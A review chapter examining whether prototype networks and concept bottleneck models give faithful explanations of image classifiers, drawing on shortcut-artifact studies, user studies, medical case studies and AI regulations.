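IsoPartFormer's guarantee has a limit similar to that of the sum-of-parts model. It computes the evidence for each part from that part's own pixels, but it uses the whole image to set the part's outline. It also weights each part by its share of the object's area. A sticker could in principle change both the outline and the weight, so You and colleagues' test would be worth repeating on the outlines.

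### A sticker inside the region

A region-faithful explanation identifies the source of the evidence only as precisely as its regions allow. If a network treats the bottom of a stop sign as one part and relies on a yellow sticker there, the explanation will correctly attribute the prediction to the bottom of the sign, but it would look the same if the network had relied on the red border. An explanation that treats the whole sign as one region would be even less informative, because it would attribute a prediction based entirely on the sticker to the whole sign.

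Smaller regions would narrow down the location, but BagNet's results show that they also lower accuracy. Some ambiguity would also remain, because a BagNet patch of 33 by 33 pixels can contain a small sticker along with some of the lettering beside it.

Restricting the evidence a network can use makes it easier to find artifacts outside the object. Brendel and Bethge looked at the patches that gave BagNet the most evidence for each class and found that it often recognised a tench by fingers in front of a greenish background. Many of the tench photographs showed an angler holding the fish.

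Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, automated this kind of search for driving scenes. They trained a BagNet to decide whether a photograph contained a car, a simple task on which it was nearly as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50 (97.0% versus 97.5%). They selected the 1% of patches with the strongest evidence for "car" and used existing pixel-by-pixel labels to discard every patch that contained part of a car. The remaining patches showed objects such as rubbish bins and kerbs. To test whether the ResNet-50 had learned the same shortcuts, they copied each patch to other positions in its photograph. They report that the patches significantly influenced the network's predictions.

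The search does not require anyone to know in advance what the artifact looks like. However, it would miss a sticker on a car, because the sticker would be labeled as part of the car and the search would discard the patch. It would miss the yellow square in the traffic-sign experiment for the same reason.

None of these studies planted an artifact, and nobody appears to have published such a test for BagNet, B-cos networks, sum-of-parts models or IsoPartFormer. Hesse and colleagues tested BagNet on FunnyBirds, which does not include a shortcut. To test IsoPartFormer, an experimenter could put a yellow square on the bottom of every stop sign in the training data and compare each part's contribution on test signs with and without the square. If the square does not change the outlines of the parts, the design guarantees that only the contributions of the bottom part and its pairs can change,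 but a user who sees a picture of the bottom part may still not realise that the network is using the square.

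## Whether prototypes and named concepts mean what they seem to mean

A user who knows exactly which region the evidence came from may still not know what the network responded to there. A prototype network shows a similar patch from a training image, and a concept bottleneck model gives a word such as "octagonal". In both cases, users tend to assume that the network responded to what a person would notice.

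### Similar to the network, similar to a person

The backbone learns features that separate the classes, and nothing in ProtoPNet's training makes its similarity scores match what people see as similar. Suppose each position in the grid has two features, one for redness and one for a faint texture that people overlook. A prototype of a stop sign's lettering has the values (0.8, 0.9). The lettering on a new sign looks the same to a person but lacks the texture, so its values are (0.8, 0.1). Its squared distance from the prototype is 0.64, which gives a similarity score of only about 0.9. A patch of a red car that has the texture could match the prototype exactly and score 9.2.

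*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) argues that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. The paper tests both directions of this condition on photographs of 200 bird species.

For the first direction, they took correctly classified photographs and changed the pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes so that a prototype's best match would be in the wrong place. In one example, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the stomach more closely than it had matched the head before. They could move the best match for at least one of the five highest-scoring prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs with one backbone and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced these figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also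 lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

Noise like this doesn't occur by accident, and researchers already knew that carefully chosen noise can mislead neural networks. The second experiment is more relevant to spurious artifacts, because the change it used happens to photographs all the time.

### An artifact without a location

JPEG compression makes image files smaller but slightly distorts the whole picture. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed their training photographs to 20% quality. The compression was a Clever Hans artifact because it indicated which half of the species a bird belonged to. A real dataset could acquire such a pattern if the photographs of some classes came from a different source.

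They tested each network on photographs with the same compression scheme and on the originals.

| Backbone | Compression as in training | No compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are the same in both test sets, so the entire drop in accuracy comes from the species with compressed training images. If both halves have about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on those species fell by twice the difference in the table, or 63 to 72 points. But on test images with the artifact, the networks were 2.6 to 4.7 points more accurate than ProtoPNets trained without any compression, so a developer who tested only on images from the same sources would have seen an improvement.

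The explanations did not reveal the network's dependence on compression. For a compressed photograph, the network displayed matches that made sense to a person. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the similarity scores dropped sharply even though the bird looked the same. Some scores dropped by a larger factor than others, and in the plotted examples this changed which prototypes scored highest.

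A heatmap could not have shown that compression was the artifact, because heatmaps mark places and the compression was everywhere, including the parts of the bird that a user would expect to see highlighted. More precise heatmaps such as PRP's have the same limitation, and so do region-faithful designs, because the head of a compressed bird is also compressed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI or ultrasound images could have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

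Compressing each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, reduced the problem because compression no longer predicted the class. The networks then reached 75 to 77% accuracy on the compressed test set and 76 to 78% on the original one. The similarity scores became less erratic, though not completely stable. This remedy works only if the developer already suspects compression.

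A developer can find out what a match depends on by changing one property of the image at a time. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, recommends, for instance, changing the colour and checking whether the prototype still responds. The review also discusses having a vision-language model (which processes both images and text) describe what a patch and a prototype have in common, but warns that this description is a post-hoc explanation and conveys only what the vision-language model finds in the picture.

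### Bird species and car prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. They used ProtoViT, whose training normally projects each prototype onto the nearest patches from training images of its own class. In the first version, they randomly assigned car photographs to the bird species and projected the prototypes onto those photographs instead. In the second, they replaced each prototype in a trained network with its closest match among all the car photographs, then trained the network further.

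| Backbone | Bird prototypes | Trained with car prototypes | Closest car patches, then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

The network lost only 1.5 points with the best backbone when it recognised birds by their similarity to cars. In one explanation, the most important evidence for a least auklet was the match between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

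This explanation is "correct by design" in Nauta and Seifert's sense, since the network did compute the class from these similarities, but it is useless to a person. Accuracy is probably high because prototypes can serve as reference points. Someone who knows their distance from several landmarks can work out where they are, whatever the landmarks look like. Similarly, the last layer can recover much of the information in the features from the features' similarities to enough fixed vectors, even if those vectors come from cars.

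The experiment does not show that ordinary ProtoViT explanations are meaningless. An ordinary ProtoViT takes its prototypes from birds of the right species, and the matches may well depend on features people would recognise, but the network's accuracy is no evidence that they do. The replacement also needs full access to the network, and it would not work on PIP-Net, which stores no prototype vectors.

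Baniecki and Biecek are mainly concerned with visual confirmation bias, people's tendency to find the resemblance they are looking for. Even when birds were matched with cars, they could make sense of some matches. One prototype seemed to link black wings with black car doors, and another seemed to respond to orange in both. They caution that these readings are guesses about what the network learned. Users make the same kind of guess when a bird is matched with a bird, but they are less likely to notice because two pictures of birds always have something in common. Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who controls a prototype network's training can keep a backdoor trigger out of its explanations.

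### How people read the pictures

The car experiment involved no users. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) had already tested explanations from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, BagNet and the heatmap method Grad-CAM on nearly 1,000 people. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

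In the other task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. Participants chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is the study's headline result and does not measure prototype networks separately. For the two prototype networks, Kim and colleagues also asked people to judge the matches, and their judgements differed from the networks' similarity scores.

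Participants still preferred a model with explanations, and wanted an alternative to be 6.2 to 10.9% more accurate before they would give it up. They therefore valued the explanations well beyond how much the explanations helped them spot errors.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the study for covering only two prototype networks and one dataset, and for asking for ratings on a fine scale that different people may interpret differently. They also object to its display of prototypes as rectangles, which can mislead. In one example, the network's similarity map highlighted the background, but the rectangle around that area included part of the object. Their own study covers six prototype networks and three datasets, and outlines the area of high similarity instead of drawing a rectangle around it.

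Their first experiment shows people two prototypes from different networks and asks which is better. The instructions define a good patch as one that contains identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. This tests plausibility, so a network that relied on a yellow sticker and displayed it as a prototype would do badly.

The survey in *DisParQ* (2026) comes closer to testing faithfulness. Its 120 participants saw pictures of a prototype and then a new image with four marked regions, and had to choose the region where the network located that prototype. They could do well only by predicting what the network does. But they could pass without knowing why the network chose that region. Someone who took a prototype to mean "head" would choose correctly even if the network was responding to image compression in the head region.

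Other evidence favours prototypes. In a user study in *Tell me why* (2025), which used 50 randomly selected images for each prototype, one prototype showed a bird's breast in all of its images and another showed a person in 82%. A third picked out text such as signatures, which the paper identifies as a possible unwanted bias in the dataset. Nobody had planted the signatures, so a prototype can draw attention to an artifact that occurs naturally. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people who saw prototypes were better at anticipating when a simulated racing car would fail than people who got no explanation. That study had only 25 people in each group, and its system learned to drive rather than to classify images.

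### Consistency and stability

Researchers also measure whether a prototype keeps the same meaning. A prototype is consistent if it matches the same kind of object part in different images, and stable if small changes to an image do not move the match to another part. Baniecki and Biecek cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who evaluated stability using deliberately altered images. Hoffmann and colleagues' figure of 99.5% is in effect a very poor stability result.

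Users can sometimes repair an inconsistent prototype. In *Personalized Interpretability*, participants first decided whether a prototype mixed two concepts. If they thought it did, they sorted its patches into two groups, and the method made two new prototypes from these groups. The participants then judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the original.

A prototype can be consistent and stable even when the user misunderstands it. For example, it could respond to a yellow sticker on every stop sign, or always match a bird's head but depend on a texture that nobody notices. Poor scores are a good reason to distrust a prototype's picture, but good scores rule out only some of the ways it can mislead.

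### How a concept score carries more than its name

A concept bottleneck model seems to avoid the guesswork, because its developers decide in advance what each concept should mean. But a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than the name of the concept suggests. Suppose a network gives "octagonal" a score of 0.95 for stop signs with a sticker and 0.75 for those without. A user would read both as "yes". If the last layer computes the class score as

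stop = 10 × octagonal − 8.5

the result is 1.0 with the sticker and −1.0 without it. The prediction depends on the sticker although the explanation contains only a correct statement about the shape. This is leakage through the value of a concept score, as opposed to leakage between regions of the image.

The risk is greatest when developers train the concept detector and the last layer together, because training can then lower the classification error by adjusting the detector's scores in ways unrelated to the concepts. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the information in this example, but it does not solve the problem in general, because a network can also recognise the class first and then output the concepts that usually go with it.

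### Random concepts that work almost as well

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied a kind of bottleneck that takes less work to build. Developers keep an ordinary trained backbone unchanged and learn how to compute concept scores from its features, using concept labels from a separate dataset or a vision-language model. The network still predicts from the concept scores, so it is self-explaining despite the name "post-hoc".

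The researchers replaced the concepts with meaningless random combinations of the backbone's features. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose as they added more random concepts and came close to that of bottlenecks with the same number of real concepts.

For example, suppose the backbone produces two features with the values 3 and 2, and two meaningless concepts are their sum, 5, and their difference, 1. Half of 5 + 1 is 3 and half of 5 − 1 is 2, so the last layer can recover both features and classify the image as if there were no bottleneck. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible when the features lie in a flat space with no more dimensions than there are random concepts. Real features meet this condition at best approximately.

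A direct test of the concepts used synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. The correct rule from concepts to classes is known for these images, so the test compared the model's learned last layer with the correct rule, applying both to the same concept scores.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
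|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision-language model) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned layer was almost always right, even when the concept scores were badly wrong, because it had learned to use the scores as they were, regardless of their names. In the last row, guessing would have been right about 3% of the time.

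Random errors in the labels did little harm because they cancelled out in training, but systematic errors did not cancel out, such as when a labelling model applies the label "boat" wherever there is water. CLIP and Grounding DINO may have done worse in the test than they would in practice, because they learned from natural images and the test used geometric shapes on a white background.

A concept detector's accuracy doesn't show that it detects the concept itself, either. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained simple detectors for 148 concepts on the features of a standard network. For a concept such as "horse", they collected images without a horse that the detector had mistaken for horse images, and trained a second detector to recognise those. The second detector had never trained on images of horses, but it could still tell images with horses from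 images without them. Across all the concepts, the second detectors were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the original ones and 50% for guessing. Much of the original detectors' accuracy may therefore come from things that tend to appear alongside the concept.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Most of these studies use CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that is also the standard test for concept bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues used majority votes to give every photograph of a species the same labels for their 112 concepts, so a photograph has a label for the colour of the bird's legs even when the legs are hidden.

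Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these labels with the original annotations, in which one person had described each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A detector that relied only on what was visible would therefore match the species labels about 82% of the time. The audited concept bottleneck model matched them 94.8% of the time, so it must have inferred some concepts from the species.

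They also trained classifiers to predict the species from the per-image annotations alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the bottleneck model. The researchers do not treat 37.5% as a strict limit, because the annotations contain errors and a network can detect finer differences than a yes-or-no label records. Even so, the gap is large enough to question where the bottleneck model's extra accuracy comes from.

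Some models base their predictions on more than the concept scores shown to the user. Concept embedding models, a later variant, pass a whole vector for each concept to the last layer, but the user sees only one number per concept. These models reached 76.9% accuracy, while a classifier that received only the visible scores reached 69.7%.

The concept scores contain the rest of the class information. Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each feature could use, trained the models on concepts alone, and then measured how well a simple classifier could predict the species from the scores.

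| Backbone | Largest area per feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

They conclude that most of the class information in ResNet50's concept scores comes from outside a local patch. Some of that information may be legitimate, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing. The backbones also differ in more than the size of the image area behind each score. Training the concepts and the classes together raised BagNet-33's species accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, and this is hard to explain except by leakage.

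Restricting each score to a small patch did not ensure that it came from the right patch. In the BagNet-33 model, the strongest response for head concepts was near the head in 80% of cases, but for body concepts it was near the body in only 18%. The model often used the head instead, presumably because the head is good evidence for the species, which determines all the labels.

The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, but a user reading the scores would have seen almost no change.

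These results also cast doubt on the repair that Koh and colleagues propose, in which a user corrects a wrong concept. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the last layer has learned to use it as evidence about the species, so a person who corrects the score after looking at the beak supplies a number with a different meaning. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections. They accept that leakage can be harmless when the list of concepts is incomplete, as long as developers know where it comes from.

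### Swapping the detectors

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, reached a more favourable result on the same birds. They trained five concept bottleneck models independently and combined the concept detector of one with the last layer of another. The combination should work if "octagonal" means the same thing in both models, but if one model's score also encodes information in a way specific to that model, the other's last layer won't be able to use it.

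On a synthetic task with five classes, the test clearly exposed leakage. When training put little weight on concept accuracy, the models classified 99.6% of images correctly with their own detectors and 20.5% with another model's, about the same as guessing. Their concept scores agreed with the true concepts only 51.6% of the time. With a hundred times as much weight on the concepts, swapping detectors did not reduce classification accuracy.

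On the birds, accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection there is mostly reliable. This need not contradict the audit, because the two tests detect different failures. Swapping detects codes that are specific to one model. If all five detectors infer body colour from the head, they remain interchangeable, as would five detectors that had all learned to report "octagonal" when they found a yellow sticker. The swapping test would therefore miss a shortcut in the shared training data.

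The labels make such a shared shortcut likely. When the researchers gave the last layers the true concept labels instead of predicted ones, accuracy was 99.5%. With the per-image annotations, accuracy in the audit was only 37.5%. Accuracy differs because Koh and colleagues' labels are identical for all birds of a species and so nearly identify the species.

The swapped detectors did disagree on individual images. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for grey legs, and the model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird. Users could treat such disagreement as a sign that a concept score is unreliable, although agreement would not show that the score is reliable.

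### Are named concepts easier to check?

Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models over prototype networks for applications where security matters. They argue that a fixed list of concepts leaves fewer opportunities for shortcuts, and that any remaining shortcut will at least have a name. They also expect backdoors to be easier to discover, because a user can compare the named concepts with the image.

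Users can recognize a false named concept more easily than an unreasonable prototype match. If a network that relies on a sticker to recognize stop signs is shown one without the sticker and outputs "octagonal: no", anyone can see the mistake. A prototype network would output a lower similarity to some patch, and the user could not tell whether that was reasonable.

But this comparison only checks whether the concept is present, and a user looking for artifacts needs to know why the network reported it. On a stop sign with a sticker, "octagonal: yes" is true even if the network derived it from the sticker. The user can see the mistake only when the sticker is missing, which may not happen until the system is in use. The user must also be able to judge whether the concept is present, which is easy for an octagon and much harder for a bone spur.

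The claim that any remaining shortcut will have a name is weaker. The bird models used the head as evidence for concepts named after the body, and a sticker or JPEG compression would normally not be on the list of concepts.

Named concepts have another advantage, because an experimenter knows from the name what to remove. If blurring the beak leaves the "curved beak" score unchanged, the score does not depend on the beak. With a prototype, the experimenter would first have to guess what it stands for. Developers can also improve the labels. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the BagNet-33 model on per-image annotations, the strongest response for body concepts was near the body in 46% of cases, up from 18%. For tail and leg concepts, it was still near the right part in only 8% and 4% of cases, and the accuracy of species predictions based on the concept scores fell from 42.8% to 25.2%.

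## What safety-critical use requires

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what people use it for. In a safety argument (a structured, evidence-based case that a system is safe enough for a stated use), explanations could help developers find shortcuts before release, operators decide whether to trust a single prediction, or investigators work out why a system failed.

Developers who search for shortcuts before release don't need every explanation to reveal a shortcut, because it usually affects many images and they can look at many explanations. If explanations show a sticker in only 10% of the images where the network relied on it, a reviewer who checks the explanations for 50 of those images still has a 99.5% chance of seeing the sticker in at least one, provided the omissions are independent. False alarms take time, but developers can check each one by testing the network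 with and without the suspected feature. The search fails if the explanations always omit the artifact, as with JPEG compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' networks.

A radiologist deciding about one patient has only one explanation to go by. This is the most demanding use, because the explanation has to be faithful for that image and the radiologist has to understand it correctly. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, post-hoc heatmaps are often too coarse for medicine, but ProtoPNet's enlarged maps have the same weakness. In an automated car, nobody has time to study a heatmap before the car reaches the stop sign, so explanations can make traffic-sign recognition safer only before release or after an accident.

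Accident investigators have more time and can run experiments. If a car drove past a stop sign with a sticker on it, they can remove the sticker from the recorded image and run the same version of the network again. They only need the explanation to help them choose what to remove, because the experiment shows whether removing it changes the output. With a self-explaining network, they can also recompute which prototypes or concepts decided the class, but not what in the image activated them.

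### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately (Article 13). Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, notice malfunctions, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

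Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates training data. The altered stop signs in *BadNets* are an example. Accidental Clever Hans artifacts fit better under Article 10, which requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety.

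An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act as adopted in 2024 included medical devices among those products. These articles do not apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle-approval rules.

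ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misjudging a scene. Developers who follow it classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and work to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. If a network needs a sticker to recognise stop signs, a stop sign without one is a hazardous scenario, and it remains unknown until somebody suspects that the network relies on the sticker. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under this standard, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the quality of its data and support an assurance argument with evidence, which could include explanations.

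In June 2024, the US, Canadian and British medical device regulators published joint principles on transparency. The principles ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reaches a result. They define explainability as the degree to which that logic can be explained in a way a person can understand. A January 2025 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats to AI devices.

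None of these texts appears to set a measure of faithfulness, let alone a minimum score. Article 14 implies that explanations must be somewhat faithful, because an overseer who relies on an unfaithful one can't interpret the output correctly. But a manufacturer could respond to Article 14 by testing only whether users find the explanations clear, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A developer who wants to claim faithfulness has to choose a measure and justify it, and Shanklin and colleagues showed that reasonable measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

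### Pedestrian detection

Conventional safety engineering breaks a requirement into smaller ones and traces each to the software that fulfils it. This is hard when the software consists of millions of learned weights. In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021) tried to do this for pedestrian detection.

Feifel and colleagues' method, called center, scale and prototype prediction (CSPP), learns an internal feature space with an explicit structure, so developers can write requirements for it. Feifel and colleagues broke the requirements down and traced them to source code and other products of the development process. Their evidence that the trained network meets the requirements for the feature space is qualitative.

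*Leveraging Interpretability* (2021) presents a related detector that learns vectors for body parts, which the developers define as concepts in advance. The paper also states that a safety argument for a neural network must involve quantifiable evidence. By that standard, the work on CSPP shows how to organise a safety argument but does not supply all the evidence the argument needs.

The names of the body parts can mislead, as concept names can in a concept bottleneck model. If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, features labelled "legs" could respond partly to the white stripes. The developers could test for this by adding stripes under every pedestrian in the training data.

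### Coloured patches and emergency-room x-rays

In one medical case, a self-explaining network did help people find and correct shortcuts. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained PIP-Net on photographs of skin lesions and x-rays of bones. In the skin dataset, half of the benign images contain coloured calibration patches, and none of the malignant ones do. The patch is therefore a Clever Hans artifact for "benign", and researchers already knew about it.

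Nauta and colleagues used existing outlines of the patches to find the prototypes that had learned them. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where the network found it overlapped with a patch, and 43 prototypes qualified. To check that the network relied on the patches, they tested it on malignant images with a patch pasted in. They then set the weights of these 43 prototypes to zero, without retraining. The table gives the share of images the network classified correctly.

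| Test images | Original network | Patch prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, no patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 99.9% |

Pasting in a patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 57.9 percentage points before the repair and by only 3.6 points after it. This is strong evidence that most of the patch's effect came through the disabled prototypes. In the traffic-sign experiment, by contrast, deleting the suspicious prototypes had failed.

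Several differences might explain the better result. Nauta and colleagues disabled dozens of prototypes found with outlines, while Gautam and colleagues deleted one or two picked by eye. PIP-Net also has no negative weights, so a prototype that stands for a patch can't lower the score for "malignant". No experiment has separated these explanations. Nauta and colleagues point out that a person could find the patch-related prototypes by looking through the 119 relevant ones, but did not test this on the skin images.

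The repaired network still classified 99.9% of benign images with a patch correctly, compared with 93.8% of those without. These are different photographs, and the ones with patches may be easier to classify. The patch could also still be adding to the "benign" score through the remaining prototypes. Erasing the patches from the benign images and running the network again would distinguish between these explanations. The repaired network also missed about three in ten malignant lesions, so removing a shortcut did not by itself make it accurate enough to rely on.

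The hip x-rays, from a Dutch hospital, are better evidence that explanations can reveal an artifact to someone who isn't looking for a particular one. PIP-Net detected fractures with 94.0% accuracy. When Nauta and colleagues looked through its prototypes, they found that 20 of the 42 relevant to fractures responded only to one type of view, which the hospital takes only of immobile patients in the emergency room. Immobile patients are much more likely to have a broken hip, so a network can use the type of view to predict the label without detecting the fracture itself.

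With these prototypes disabled, the network gave zero scores to about half of the images with that view, so it left them unclassified. This is safer than predicting from the type of view, but the network would then be no help with many of the patients most likely to have a fracture.

The prototypes also revealed problems with the data. Some hip x-rays had text in the corner, and the ankle images included casts and splints from follow-up visits that the researchers had meant to exclude. Other prototypes were ambiguous. The most relevant prototype for hip fractures marked the joint, although the fracture was often slightly below it. The researchers suggest that this prototype may respond to signs of bone degeneration, which becomes more common with age. The second most relevant prototype sometimes marked an area below the fracture, and the researchers leave open whether the network had learned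 another shortcut. They judged all these pictures by eye and did not test whether the network had used the marked pixels.

PIP-Net has been less successful on chest x-rays. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which introduces a different self-explaining network, reports a test of PIP-Net on 668 images with 14 labels. PIP-Net produced meaningful predictions for only two labels, "no finding" and "support devices", and every reported measure for the other 12 was zero. These uniform zeros point to a failure in training or in adapting PIP-Net to images with several labels, so the test provides little evidence about its explanations. It shows that a developer can't assume the method will work on a new medical task.

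### Artifacts nobody suspects

Knowing about an artifact in advance makes it much easier to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested detection without that knowledge. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand x-rays, knee x-rays or dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on the artifact only if adding it to images of other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the class it was planted in. For comparison, they also trained networks that did not use the artifacts.

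Researchers tested three kinds of post-hoc explanation. Heatmaps generally highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it. But they also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it, so an inspector could reject a sound network. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

To simulate an inspector who doesn't know about the artifact, Adebayo and colleagues explained images without it and compared the heatmaps of the two kinds of network. For hand x-rays and the tag, three of the four heatmap methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own guideline, so the heatmaps did differ. But an inspector normally has no sound network to compare with, and a difference doesn't reveal its cause.

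They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants learned about possible artifacts beforehand. The explanations included heatmaps from SmoothGrad; results from TCAV, which measures how strongly the prediction depends on a user-defined concept; and results from influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on the prediction. The table gives median ratings.

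| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Network using artifact, not told | Network using artifact, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues correctly conclude that none of the methods helped uninformed participants conclusively reject the faulty network. However, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3 without lowering that of the sound network, so they seem to have made people somewhat more cautious. Only participants who knew about possible artifacts and used TCAV gave a median rating below the middle of the scale.

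*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even for unknown artifacts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. Neither study tested self-explaining networks. Donnelly and colleagues tested them with planted squares, but asked participants to remove prototypes that focused on the squares, so participants knew what to look for. The hip x-rays are a more realistic case, but only one, and the inspectors were researchers interested in shortcuts who worked with a hospital.

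Delzer and Bender studied what happens once developers know the shortcut. They trained ordinary networks on small datasets, most with 800 training images. In one dataset, tissue images from two hospitals had different colours, and the colour predicted the diagnosis in 98% of the training and validation images. Accuracy was 99.0% on the validation images but only 55.3% on test images in which colour no longer predicted the diagnosis.

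Most of the repair methods Delzer and Bender compared require labels showing which images contain the shortcut feature. They tried to get these labels by clustering heatmaps, but got no usable ones for four of the nine versions of their datasets, even though they already knew the answer and adjusted the method extensively. In some cases, the clusters showed other patterns, such as black bars across tissue images or the background colour of portraits. Delzer and Bender treat these as distractions, but a developer looking for unsuspected artifacts might want to know about them.

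The repair method that achieved the highest average accuracy in six of nine comparisons does not require such labels. It makes small, realistic changes to an image until the network changes its prediction. An expert then judges whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. In these comparisons, the expert was another network trained on data without the shortcut, which a developer facing an unknown artifact would not have. In one version of the tissue dataset, the method did not improve average accuracy.

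Once a developer has identified the artifact, repairing the model may need very little data. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights of one layer so that the features of an image with the artifact lead to the same output as those of its clean counterpart. The paper reports that one cleaned image can be enough. But the developer has to know what to clean, so finding the artifact is the more important problem.

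### What a planted-artifact test can certify

Suppose a developer plants a sticker in the training data and collects test images on which the sticker changes the network's prediction. An image counts as a miss if the explanation does not show the sticker. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of finding no misses in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

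p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Images without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With no misses in 300 images, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise the limit to about 1.6%. A limit of 1% is more than enough for a search before release, but it may not be enough for an operator's check. If such an artifact affected 100,000 predictions a year, a 1% miss rate would mean 1,000 misleading explanations each year.

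The images have to be independent. In a video dataset such as LISA, 30 frames of the same sign may all succeed or fail together. If 300 frames show only ten different signs, the effective sample could be as small as ten, and the upper limit would be 26%.

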